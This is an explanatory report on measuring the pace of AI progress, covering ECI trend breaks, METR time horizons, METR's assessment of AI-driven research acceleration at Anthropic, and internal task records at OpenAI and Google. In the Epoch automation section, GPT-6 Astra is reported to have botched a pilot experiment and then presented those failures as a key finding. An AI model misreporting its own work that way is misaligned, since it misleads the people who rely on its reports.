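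Using only record-setting models tends to make frontier scores slightly too high, because a record is partly luck. A constant bias doesn't affect the slope, but the bias grows if evaluators test more models every year, because the best of 50 noisy scores benefits more from luck, on average, than the best of 10.

### Testing for a break

To test whether progress has sped up, the evaluator fits a line that can bend once:

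*capability = start + slope × time + change × time since the break*

The last term is zero before the break. The speed-up is (slope + change) ÷ slope. If capability grew by 8 points a year before the break and the change is 7, the new rate is 15 points a year, about 1.9 times the old rate. A computer can find the date of the break by trying every possible date and keeping the one that gives the line the best fit to the data.

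A line whose slope can change partway through always fits the data at least as well as a straight line, because the change can be set to zero. A better fit is therefore weak evidence of a change in the rate of progress unless the evaluator knows how much improvement to expect by chance. One way to estimate this is to simulate many series with no change in slope and fit both kinds of line to each.

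Ho and colleagues ran simulations of this kind. They simulated models and benchmarks, sped up the models' progress at a known date and applied their method to the resulting scores. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set factor. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months when the acceleration affected all the models. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Detection took about four times as long when noise rose from half the usual level to four times the usual level.

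The method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If an evaluator thinks there is a one in five chance that progress has recently sped up, and the method detects every real acceleration, an alarm raises that chance only to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate rather than as a finding.

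On the real data, the method put a break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2. Other analyses also find a change that year but differ on its size. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration for the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration for METR's time horizon in October 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, compares METR's original doubling time of seven months with one of about 3.5 months for recent models, which would be a 100% acceleration. The date is also uncertain. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* thought the break in METR's data could fall anywhere up to about mid-2024.

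Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four measures and found a clear acceleration in several of them. The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

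### What can look like a change in the rate

Changing the tests can make progress seem to accelerate when it hasn't, or hide a real acceleration. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 4 hours 49 minutes, a gain of 1.1 doublings. On the tasks METR introduced in January 2026, their horizons were 3 hours 34 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes, a gain of 0.6 doublings. Combining the old figure for GPT-5 with the new one for Opus 4.5 would give a gain of 1.2 doublings, twice the gain measured on the new tasks. METR changed its tasks again in November 2026, so results from the November tasks can be combined in a trend only with results for older models that METR has measured on the same tasks.

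Recalculating scores can also distort a trend. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 got a record ECI of 174, 8 points above GPT-6 Astra's score in September. That would be about three times the usual pace, but Epoch AI also changed its statistical method in November, which may account for some of the gap. An evaluator should take every score in a trend from the same calculation. Within one calculation, the choice of anchor models doesn't affect the comparison, because stretching the whole scale changes the slopes before and after a possible change in the trend by the same factor.

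Release dates are another source of error because companies don't release models as soon as they are ready. Suppose a company's best internal model improves steadily, and the company normally waits six months before releasing it. If the company cuts the delay to one month over the course of a year, the public sees 17 months of progress in 12. The measured rate rises by about 40%, although the company's internal progress has not sped up. A longer delay looks like a slowdown followed by a jump.

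Spending per task can also rise from year to year. When the Center for AI Safety gave agents more time, software and money on the Remote Labor Index, the newest models benefited, but the older scores stayed as they were. If evaluators double their budgets every year, the slope reflects both better models and bigger budgets. If they switch to doubling every six months, the trend will steepen even if models keep improving at the same rate. Holding the budget fixed avoids this, though it can understate progress if newer models make better use of a large budget. Running at least one older model at the new budget shows how much of the gain comes from spending.

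Occupational task tests are too new to measure the rate of progress reliably or test for a change in it. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index date from 2025, and APEX-Agents and GDPx from 2026. Three record scores are too few to test whether the Remote Labor Index's rise from 2.5% to 4.2% to 15.8% is the sharp acceleration it appears to be, because a line with one bend has four unknowns (the starting level, the initial slope, the change in slope and the date of the change). The last record also came from the more generous set-up.

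Scores that start low also tend to rise faster and faster even when capability grows at a steady rate. On the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, a model series that gains the same amount of capability each time could score 2%, 5%, 13%, 29% and 53%. Above 50%, the gains in score shrink. Until these tests have several years of results, an evaluator can use them to check a trend from another measure but can't get a reliable trend from them alone.

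### Converting ECI points into hours

A trend in the ECI is easier to interpret if the evaluator can translate it into human working time. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a capability estimate and a METR time horizon, fitted a line to about 60% of them and checked it on the rest. The result was

*time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)*

in minutes, with capability on the paper's original scale. The fit was good, with an *R*² of 0.85 (the share of the variation that the formula explains), compared with a median of 0.62 for formulas based on a single benchmark.

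By this formula, a gain of ln 2 ÷ 3.69, or 0.19 units, doubles the time horizon. That is 4.5 or 5.5 ECI points, again depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so at the ECI's launch about 5 points matched one doubling. Starting from GPT-5, with an ECI of 150 and a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the rule is

*time horizon = 2 h 17 min × 2^((ECI − 150) ÷ 5)*

A score of 169 is 19 points above GPT-5, or 3.8 doublings, which gives about 32 hours. A score of 174 is 4.8 doublings above GPT-5, which gives about 64 hours. Small changes to the rule make a large difference this far above GPT-5.

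| Assumptions | ECI 166 | ECI 169 | ECI 174 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points per doubling | 21 hours | 32 hours | 64 hours |
| 4.5 points per doubling | 27 hours | 43 hours | 92 hours |
| 5.5 points per doubling | 17 hours | 25 hours | 47 hours |
| 5 points per doubling, GPT-5 at 3 h 34 min | 33 hours | 50 hours | 99 hours |

The last row starts from GPT-5's horizon on METR's tasks of January 2026.

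METR's latest measurements fit the rule fairly well. The rule converts GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 166 to a time horizon of 21 or 33 hours, and METR reportedly found in November that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the rule's estimate was too low by at most a factor of two. Under the rule, an ECI rising by 16 points a year would double the time horizon every 3.8 months, close to METR's figure of 3.6 months. But this is a weak test, because estimates of long time horizons are so uncertain that many other rules would also have fit.

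There are also reasons to expect the rule to fail at higher scores. Ho and colleagues fitted it when the best models had horizons of a few hours, and the same number of points may not produce a doubling when tasks take weeks. Part of the fit comes from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where doublings were easy, so each later doubling may take more than 5 points.

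The two measures also test different things. METR's tasks are mostly programming and machine learning, while the ECI includes a lot of mathematics and science. A company that concentrated on mathematics could raise its ECI without lengthening its time horizon much. Claims that depend on the conversion are therefore less certain than claims based on direct measurements. One example is Naam's claim that extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own staff's work.

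### Whether "faster" depends on the scale

The ECI has risen in roughly straight lines while the time horizon has grown exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that these are essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes, and that nobody knows which axis is right. To say that progress is speeding up, an evaluator needs an interval scale, on which each extra unit is the same amount of capability, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of heat. Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has this property.

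To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose five models set successive records six months apart, and each 5-point rise in the ECI corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon.

| Release | ECI | Time horizon | Number of records so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 130 | 15 minutes | 1 |
| July, year 1 | 135 | 30 minutes | 2 |
| January, year 2 | 140 | 1 hour | 3 |
| July, year 2 | 150 | 4 hours | 4 |
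| January, year 3 | 160 | 16 hours | 5 |

The ECI, hours and the count of records all rank the models in the same order, but they show different patterns of progress. On the ECI, the rate of progress doubles once, in January of year 2. In hours, the rate increases at every step, and in records it stays constant.

Nobody would use the number of records to measure capability, but Lewis thinks the other two measures have a milder form of the same defect. Few people believe that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined, though this would follow if capability were proportional to hours, since the horizon went from about 5 hours to about 12. Taking logarithms avoids this conclusion, but the person drawing the chart has to choose to do so.

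The ECI's intervals depend on the shape of its curve, and other shapes fit benchmark scores about as well. Lewis considers this a minor problem because a different curve would not change the broad picture much.

Lewis's more serious objection is that the ECI assumes the curve relating capability to score has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, scores can only be used to rank models. The assumption would matter less if the set of benchmarks stayed fixed, but people build new ones to separate current models. If they changed how they built benchmarks in 2024, the ECI's growth rate could change even if the pace of AI progress did not. METR also chooses tasks that suit current models, so Lewis thinks a shared flaw could explain why both measures accelerated that year.

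The measures could share a flaw, but only some kinds of flaw would create a false acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) suggests that the ECI may tend to produce straight lines because developers respond to benchmarks and benchmark builders respond to models. That tendency would hide an acceleration, so a bend that appeared despite it would be stronger evidence. For Lewis to be right, the relationship between tests and models must have changed at about the time that reasoning models appeared. This isn't far-fetched, since reasoning models did unusually well on the kinds of question that benchmarks contain.

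Another reply is that a scale can be useful for forecasting even if its units don't always represent the same amount of capability. Ho and colleagues showed that extending the ECI's trend from September 2024 would have underestimated the next year's models, so a planner who relied on that forecast would have been unprepared. This reply supports the claim that "progress is ahead of the old trend" but not that "AI is improving twice as fast", which is how people usually report such results.

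Changing the scale without changing the order of the models doesn't affect which model is better, when the frontier first passed a given model, or how many months one company is behind another. It also doesn't affect a comparison of how long two companies took to get from the level of GPT-4 to that of GPT-5, because both covered the same range. But a claim that the frontier has accelerated always compares progress over different parts of the scale, so it depends on the size assigned to each part.

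METR's estimate that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months remains valid as a statement about human hours, which are an interval scale. It becomes doubtful only when read as a statement about capability in general.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The 2024 break in the rate of progress is now fairly well established on the usual scales. It is much less clear whether there has been a second one, and the most detailed evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks at the company by a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's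 *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. From all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks.

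Outsiders can check only one part of this case, an index that Anthropic built. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. That is a plausible reason for a company with close rivals, but readers still have to take METR's word for much of the case.

#### A faster rate or a single jump

The same scores could come from one large jump followed by progress at the old rate. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year. It will be 20 points higher after eight months if it jumps by 10 points and then continues as before, or if its rate doubles to 30 points a year. The two series look almost the same early on, but after two years the first will have gained 40 points and the second 60.

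The obvious candidate for a jump is Mythos, a family of larger models that Anthropic introduced in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a single step at Mythos could fit the public models alone, but the internal models in METR's data rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's graph with other trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos fitted well if the slope also became 1.63 times as steep, or 1.69 times if the steeper slope started ten weeks later. Both fits still show an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's headline figure.

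#### Compared with what

A speed-up is the ratio of the new rate of progress to the old one, so a slow earlier rate makes it look larger. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 for Anthropic's models to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR named Anthropic's relatively slow earlier growth as a possible source of error. For example, if Anthropic went from 10 points a year to 19, it sped up 1.9 times, but 19 points a year is only 1.4 times the rate of an industry that was already gaining 13.6.

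In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. On the public ECI, the rate of improvement of OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, while that of Anthropic's models rose by a similar factor only in late 2025. If the whole industry had accelerated both times, the frontier would now be advancing four times as fast as it did before 2024, and it isn't.

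This explanation fits both the lower estimate for all developers and METR's public time horizons, which show no second doubling of the rate. METR had put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023, so a further 1.9-fold acceleration would have cut it to about 70 days, but the latest figure is about 110. The comparison is rough because METR's figure covers more than one company and may average over a period that began before October 2025. The mix of tasks in each index could also matter. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more agentic and coding tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end.

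#### The cause

METR guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It has no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagree among themselves. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. dprkay notes that 2 of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring. Another researcher's "favored interpretation" was a non-AI factor, which Anthropic redacted.

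If AI does explain most of a twofold acceleration, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in two steps. Capability depends on both better methods and more computing power. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

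*rate of new methods = √(labour × experiment compute)*

If compute stays the same, making methods improve two to three times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, staff gave estimates as high as 12 times. The agreement with Cotra's figure is weaker evidence than it looks. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered quickly, and it found that AI had not yet carried out major model-training tasks on its own. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused the speed-up, so it can't be evidence for that.

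The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In the public version of a document from August, the company said AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra thinks the public evidence shows that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The index has a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it doesn't establish whether the true figure is above or below 2.

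### Google's steady index

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress. The company said in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

Both reports could be right. The companies may use AI differently in research, and if nostalgebraist's explanation is correct, their progress could have accelerated at different times. The indexes may also differ in content, and nobody has put them on a common scale. By Lewis's argument, the same pattern of improvement could even appear as a straight line on one index and a bend on the other, though two indexes built from broadly similar tests are unlikely to differ that much.

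Gemini 4 Argon scored above Google's otherwise steady trend line, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. An acceleration would also begin with a model above the line, and a test for a break can't distinguish it from a one-off jump using a single result. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. If he is right and that help is growing, Google's next models should score further and further above the old line, whereas if Argon's score came from a one-off increase in investment, they should stay about the same distance above it.

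## Checking the combined measure against real work

An evaluator can check an index's predictive validity using ordinary work that nobody has turned into a benchmark. The evaluator predicts each model's result from its index score, has the models do the work, and compares the results with the predictions. Writing the predictions down first helps, because almost any result can look unsurprising afterwards.

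In such a check, the models can rank in the predicted order even when the predicted level of performance is wrong. Suppose an insurer tries models with ECI scores of 150, 160 and 170 on claims that take a person two hours, and they settle 10%, 20% and 30% of them correctly without help. The order matches the ECI scores. But a manager who had converted the score of 170 into a time horizon of about 36 hours would have expected that model to settle nearly all of the claims, not 30%.

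The check also needs models with clearly different index scores. In October 2026, Epoch AI listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. A small study of these five models could hardly confirm or refute the index, because chance variation in its results would easily outweigh a 3-point difference.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

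In February 2026, Anson Ho tried to get the best AI agents to do some of his regular tasks as a researcher at Epoch AI. They failed at all of them, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends repeating such tests regularly to track AI's effect on actual jobs.

Epoch AI has since expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports, a collection of tasks that its staff do regularly. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

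*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each. Graders used rubrics based on what they would expect from an employee's work, and a score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task.

The models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They were worse at picking up a pattern from examples or deciding what was worth doing. Fable 5.1 was given many samples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, while the group's designer had made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

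Hong and colleagues say that a manager would have rejected or sent back the models' work on each task if an employee had submitted it, so an average of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the work. The models may also have earned their points on the easier rubric items, for example by suggesting promising research directions without designing an experiment that anyone could run.

A rough calculation shows how much the two measures can differ. If a task has ten rubric items and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. To pass half of such tasks, it needs a 93% chance on each item. Real rubric items aren't independent, but the average score could still rise a lot before Epoch AI could hand over many tasks, and then several might pass in quick succession.

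Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI removed that task from the evaluation and now partly automates it. Removing tasks as models master them keeps the test hard, but it also holds the average down. If the chart task had stayed in as a twelfth task with a full score, the leaders' average would have been about 68%. Anyone using the reports to measure progress should therefore track both the average and the number of tasks Epoch AI has handed over to models.

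In November, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places on the ECI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both and four others on Epoch AI's tasks, and none met the standard for employees.

This shows that a model with a record ECI score can still produce unacceptable work, even for the organisation that publishes the index. It doesn't contradict the ECI, which doesn't specify what score a model would need to do an employee's work. The ECI's rankings are harder to judge. In October, the two models that did best on Epoch AI's tasks also had similar ECI scores, and open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. That fits Epoch AI's suspicion that the ECI overstates the capability of open-weight models, but they would also have struggled if they were simply less capable.

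#### What one small organisation can show

The models failed so widely that eleven tasks are enough to show they can't yet replace Epoch AI's staff, but eleven is far too few for precise comparisons. If a model's scores typically vary by 20 points from task to task, its average over 11 tasks has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. With one attempt per task, it is also impossible to tell whether a model usually fails a task or failed it by chance.

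The results are also weak evidence about other workplaces. Epoch AI's staff do research, data analysis and design on computers, and they write about AI for a living. A hospital or an insurance office has different tasks and might accept rougher work in some of them. But Epoch AI's staff know what good work looks like in their own jobs, while outside graders often have to guess. People grading AI on their own jobs may be stricter than a paying client, but Epoch AI has little to gain from showing that the top models on its own index fall short.

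The format is easy to copy, and many small studies in different workplaces would be more informative than a larger one at Epoch AI. A law firm or a charity could choose ten routine tasks, grade the AI as it would grade a new employee, and repeat this twice a year. The results would be difficult to combine because each organisation would have its own standard. The simplest figure to compare would probably be the share of tasks that each had stopped giving to people.

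### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have a much larger source of evidence because their own researchers use agents all day. OpenAI published two reports on this in 2026, both titled *Research acceleration*. The first, subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*, appeared in September. The second, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, appeared in November and compares records of research work with OpenAI's own version of the ECI.

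In the September report, OpenAI measured success on tasks that members of its research organisation had given to coding agents, rather than on test tasks. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need for them. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and its chart of success over time omits points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

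From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of the length groups. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

The November figures in Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, are for agents working without human help. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A single horizon for "AI research" hides these large differences between types of task, which a research manager would want to know about.

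These records have a big advantage over benchmarks because people needed the tasks done. Their weakness, which benchmarks don't share, is that researchers choose what to give an agent and probably keep back much of the work they expect it to fail at. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could also bias the results in either direction. It could make AI look better than it is if the tasks with clear outcomes are the tidy ones that suit AI, or worse if satisfied users move on without leaving evidence of success while dissatisfied ones complain.

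Some of OpenAI's evidence doesn't depend on a classifier. Researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This evidence shows that staff rely on agents for real work, but it is weak evidence of how good that work is. Available computing power had also grown, which may partly explain how much the agents were running.

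OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the 46%, because an agent can complete some tasks of several days with guidance and still fail at half of the three-hour tasks it attempts alone.

People also remain involved in AI research at Google, according to Google DeepMind's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The company's figures on task length come from the Gemini 4 Argon model card, dated 13 October on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page.

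### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam compared these internal records with the horizons that the ECI implies. When he matched the models, the implied 80% horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He also compared the records with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and got ratios of 111 and 114.

He also gives a larger pair of ratios. His reconstruction of the frontier on 1 September has an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so agents at OpenAI still fail about one in five tasks that take a person 12 minutes.

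In an addendum, Naam responds to critics who suggest that the ECI is the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible.

#### Whether the ECI is to blame

The conversion from ECI points to hours is uncertain, but reasonable versions of it differ by a factor of only about two for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which is too little to explain a 33-fold gap. METR's direct measurement of roughly a working week is longer than the conversion predicts, so replacing the ECI with METR's own tests would probably widen the gap.

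The ECI scores can't be the main cause either. At 5 points per doubling, a factor of 33 corresponds to about 25 points, so if the ECI alone were responsible, a model with a score of 169 should have scored about 144. That would put it below GPT-5, which is very hard to believe.

#### Whether Anthropic is ahead

Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI's figures. If Anthropic's models are much better at real research, the internal horizons at OpenAI and Google would understate what the best AI can do.

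This can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, though, because they compare models with themselves. It matters more for the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the whole frontier with the work of particular companies' models. On the public ECI, Anthropic and OpenAI were level in October, with Google 3 points behind. Anthropic could still have a bigger lead in unreleased models or in how well its staff use them.

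Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic comes from tasks with clear answers, so the assessment doesn't settle the question. Naam wants Anthropic to publish data like OpenAI's, which would be the most direct way to find out.

#### Whether some tasks were impossible

A researcher may ask an agent for something that can't be done, or that depends on a file it isn't allowed to open. Such requests fail however short they are, and they affect an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. If a share *f* of requests is impossible and METR's formula describes the rest, then

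*chance of success = (1 − f) ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^slope)*

Naam's ratio of 33 implies an 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models. With a slope of 1, the matching 50% horizon is about 26 hours. The table shows how such a model's results change as the share of impossible requests grows.

| Impossible requests | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Success on a 3-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 h 36 min | 26 hours | 90% |
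| 10% | 3 h 18 min | 21 hours | 81% |
| 15% | 1 h 39 min | 18 hours | 76% |
| 19% | 20 min | 16 hours | 73% |

If just over 19% of requests were impossible, the 80% horizon would fall to OpenAI's 12 minutes. A modest share of impossible requests could therefore explain the whole 33-fold gap at 80%, which makes the objection much stronger than it sounds.

But it doesn't fit OpenAI's other figures. In the last row, the model would succeed at about 73% of three-hour tasks, while OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. If impossible requests accounted for that whole difference, agents wouldn't reach 80% at any task length. So some of the gap may come from impossible tasks, but longer tasks at OpenAI must also be harder for AI than METR's tasks of the same length.

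The 46% also allows a rough comparison at 50% success. If success falls as tasks get longer, the agents' 50% horizon is probably two to three hours, while the ECI implies 26 hours. The ECI's figure is about 10 times as long, which is still a large gap but much smaller than the factor of 33.

#### Where the rest of the gap comes from

A tenfold gap at 50% is too large for the conversion rule to explain, so most of it probably comes from the differences between METR's tests and OpenAI's records.

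| | METR's time horizon | OpenAI's internal records |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Chosen by METR, mostly software work with clear goals | Whatever researchers asked agents to do |
| Human time | Mostly contractors new to the project, or expert estimates | OpenAI's estimates |
| Success | Mostly scored by a program | Judged by an AI classifier |
| Human help | None | Researchers can step in |

The human times alone could make a large difference. Suppose OpenAI's estimates are for someone who knows the project, and METR's contractors, who don't, would need three times as long for the same job. METR would then record six hours for a task that OpenAI records as two, even if the AI did exactly the same work.

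Counting only unaided work also lowers OpenAI's horizon. This is the fairer comparison because METR's agents work alone, but a researcher watching an agent may step in after a minute to correct a mistake the agent would have fixed by itself. The task then doesn't count as unaided, although the agent might have succeeded at it in METR's test. A researcher may also intervene only because they have changed their mind about what they want.

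Real requests are also messier than METR's tasks, as METR acknowledges. Naam credits METR with working on this gap, and cites the update by Kinniment and colleagues as part of that effort.

OpenAI could narrow down the causes by having its classifier judge runs from METR's tests, or by having METR's contractors time some of the requests from OpenAI's researchers. Until someone does this, the ratio of 33 is good evidence against using an ECI-based horizon to predict how reliably agents do unaided research, but it doesn't measure how wrong the ECI is.

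#### Whether the gap is growing

More importantly, Naam claims that the gap keeps widening. He says OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. If he is right, the ratio METR relies on to defend its trend isn't steady, and forecasts based on benchmarks will get worse every year.

However, the internal tasks were changing at the same time. OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work. Suppose that in January researchers gave agents only the easiest two-hour tasks, and the agents completed 60% of them. If researchers were also delegating difficult two-hour tasks by October, a much better agent might still complete only 60%, and its horizon would seem unchanged. METR avoids this problem by using fixed tasks, but developers can train for tasks like them, which could make agents seem to have improved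 more than they have.

The 80% horizon is also unsuitable for measuring a trend if a fixed share of requests is impossible. In the example where 19% are impossible, doubling the underlying horizon from 26 to 52 hours would also double the 80% horizon, but only from 20 to 40 minutes. If the impossible share rose by one percentage point, there would be no 80% horizon. Four months of data on such a sensitive figure can't support much of a forecast. A better test would be to keep a sample of old requests and run each new model on them, with the same grading every time.

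### Trials with people and AI together

Neither a benchmark nor a horizon measures how much a model helps someone who works with it. To measure that, researchers can randomly assign which tasks people do with AI and which they do without it, then compare the times. METR did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025 and found that AI tools made them about 20% slower.

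METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but the results became unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would have underestimated the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others, and it couldn't reliably measure the time of developers who ran several agents at once.

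Some developers also told METR that they chose tasks that suited AI when they had agents, which makes it unclear what "faster" means. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken her a week by hand. She is about 40 times faster on that task, but she would never have made the chart without AI, and it may add little to her work. METR therefore distinguishes between the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new ones and the change in the value of what people produce. In its survey of 349 technical workers, the median self-reported change in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, although METR sees reasons to doubt that the effect is so large.

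#### Comparing an older model with a newer one

In November 2026, METR published a pilot study that avoids much of this. All participants used AI to do the same task, which was to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The paper is a research note by two METR staff members, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its main research posts.

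Random assignment makes METR's pilot useful. In OpenAI's records, a newer model may look better because researchers have learned to use agents well, or worse because they are giving it harder tasks. In the pilot, the two groups differ only by chance and by the model they used, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the model. The pilot also includes the human help that horizons leave out. A model that makes mistakes but is easy to correct could do well in such a trial despite doing badly in METR's usual tests.

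The 1.8 figure compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with having no AI. It also applies to only one task, which is rather like a benchmark because a script's running time is easy to measure. A trial on choosing research questions might have found a much smaller effect, or none.

The size of the speed-up also depends on the level of performance at which METR compared the groups. Suppose a participant with Opus 4.6 cuts the script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in the first four hours of work, and to 19 in the next four. A participant with Fable 5 who reaches 19 minutes after 4.4 hours is 1.8 times as fast by METR's method, but at 4.4 hours the two scripts run at almost the same speed. Reporting the final running times alongside the hours worked would show whether a large saving in working time reflects a small or a large improvement in the script.

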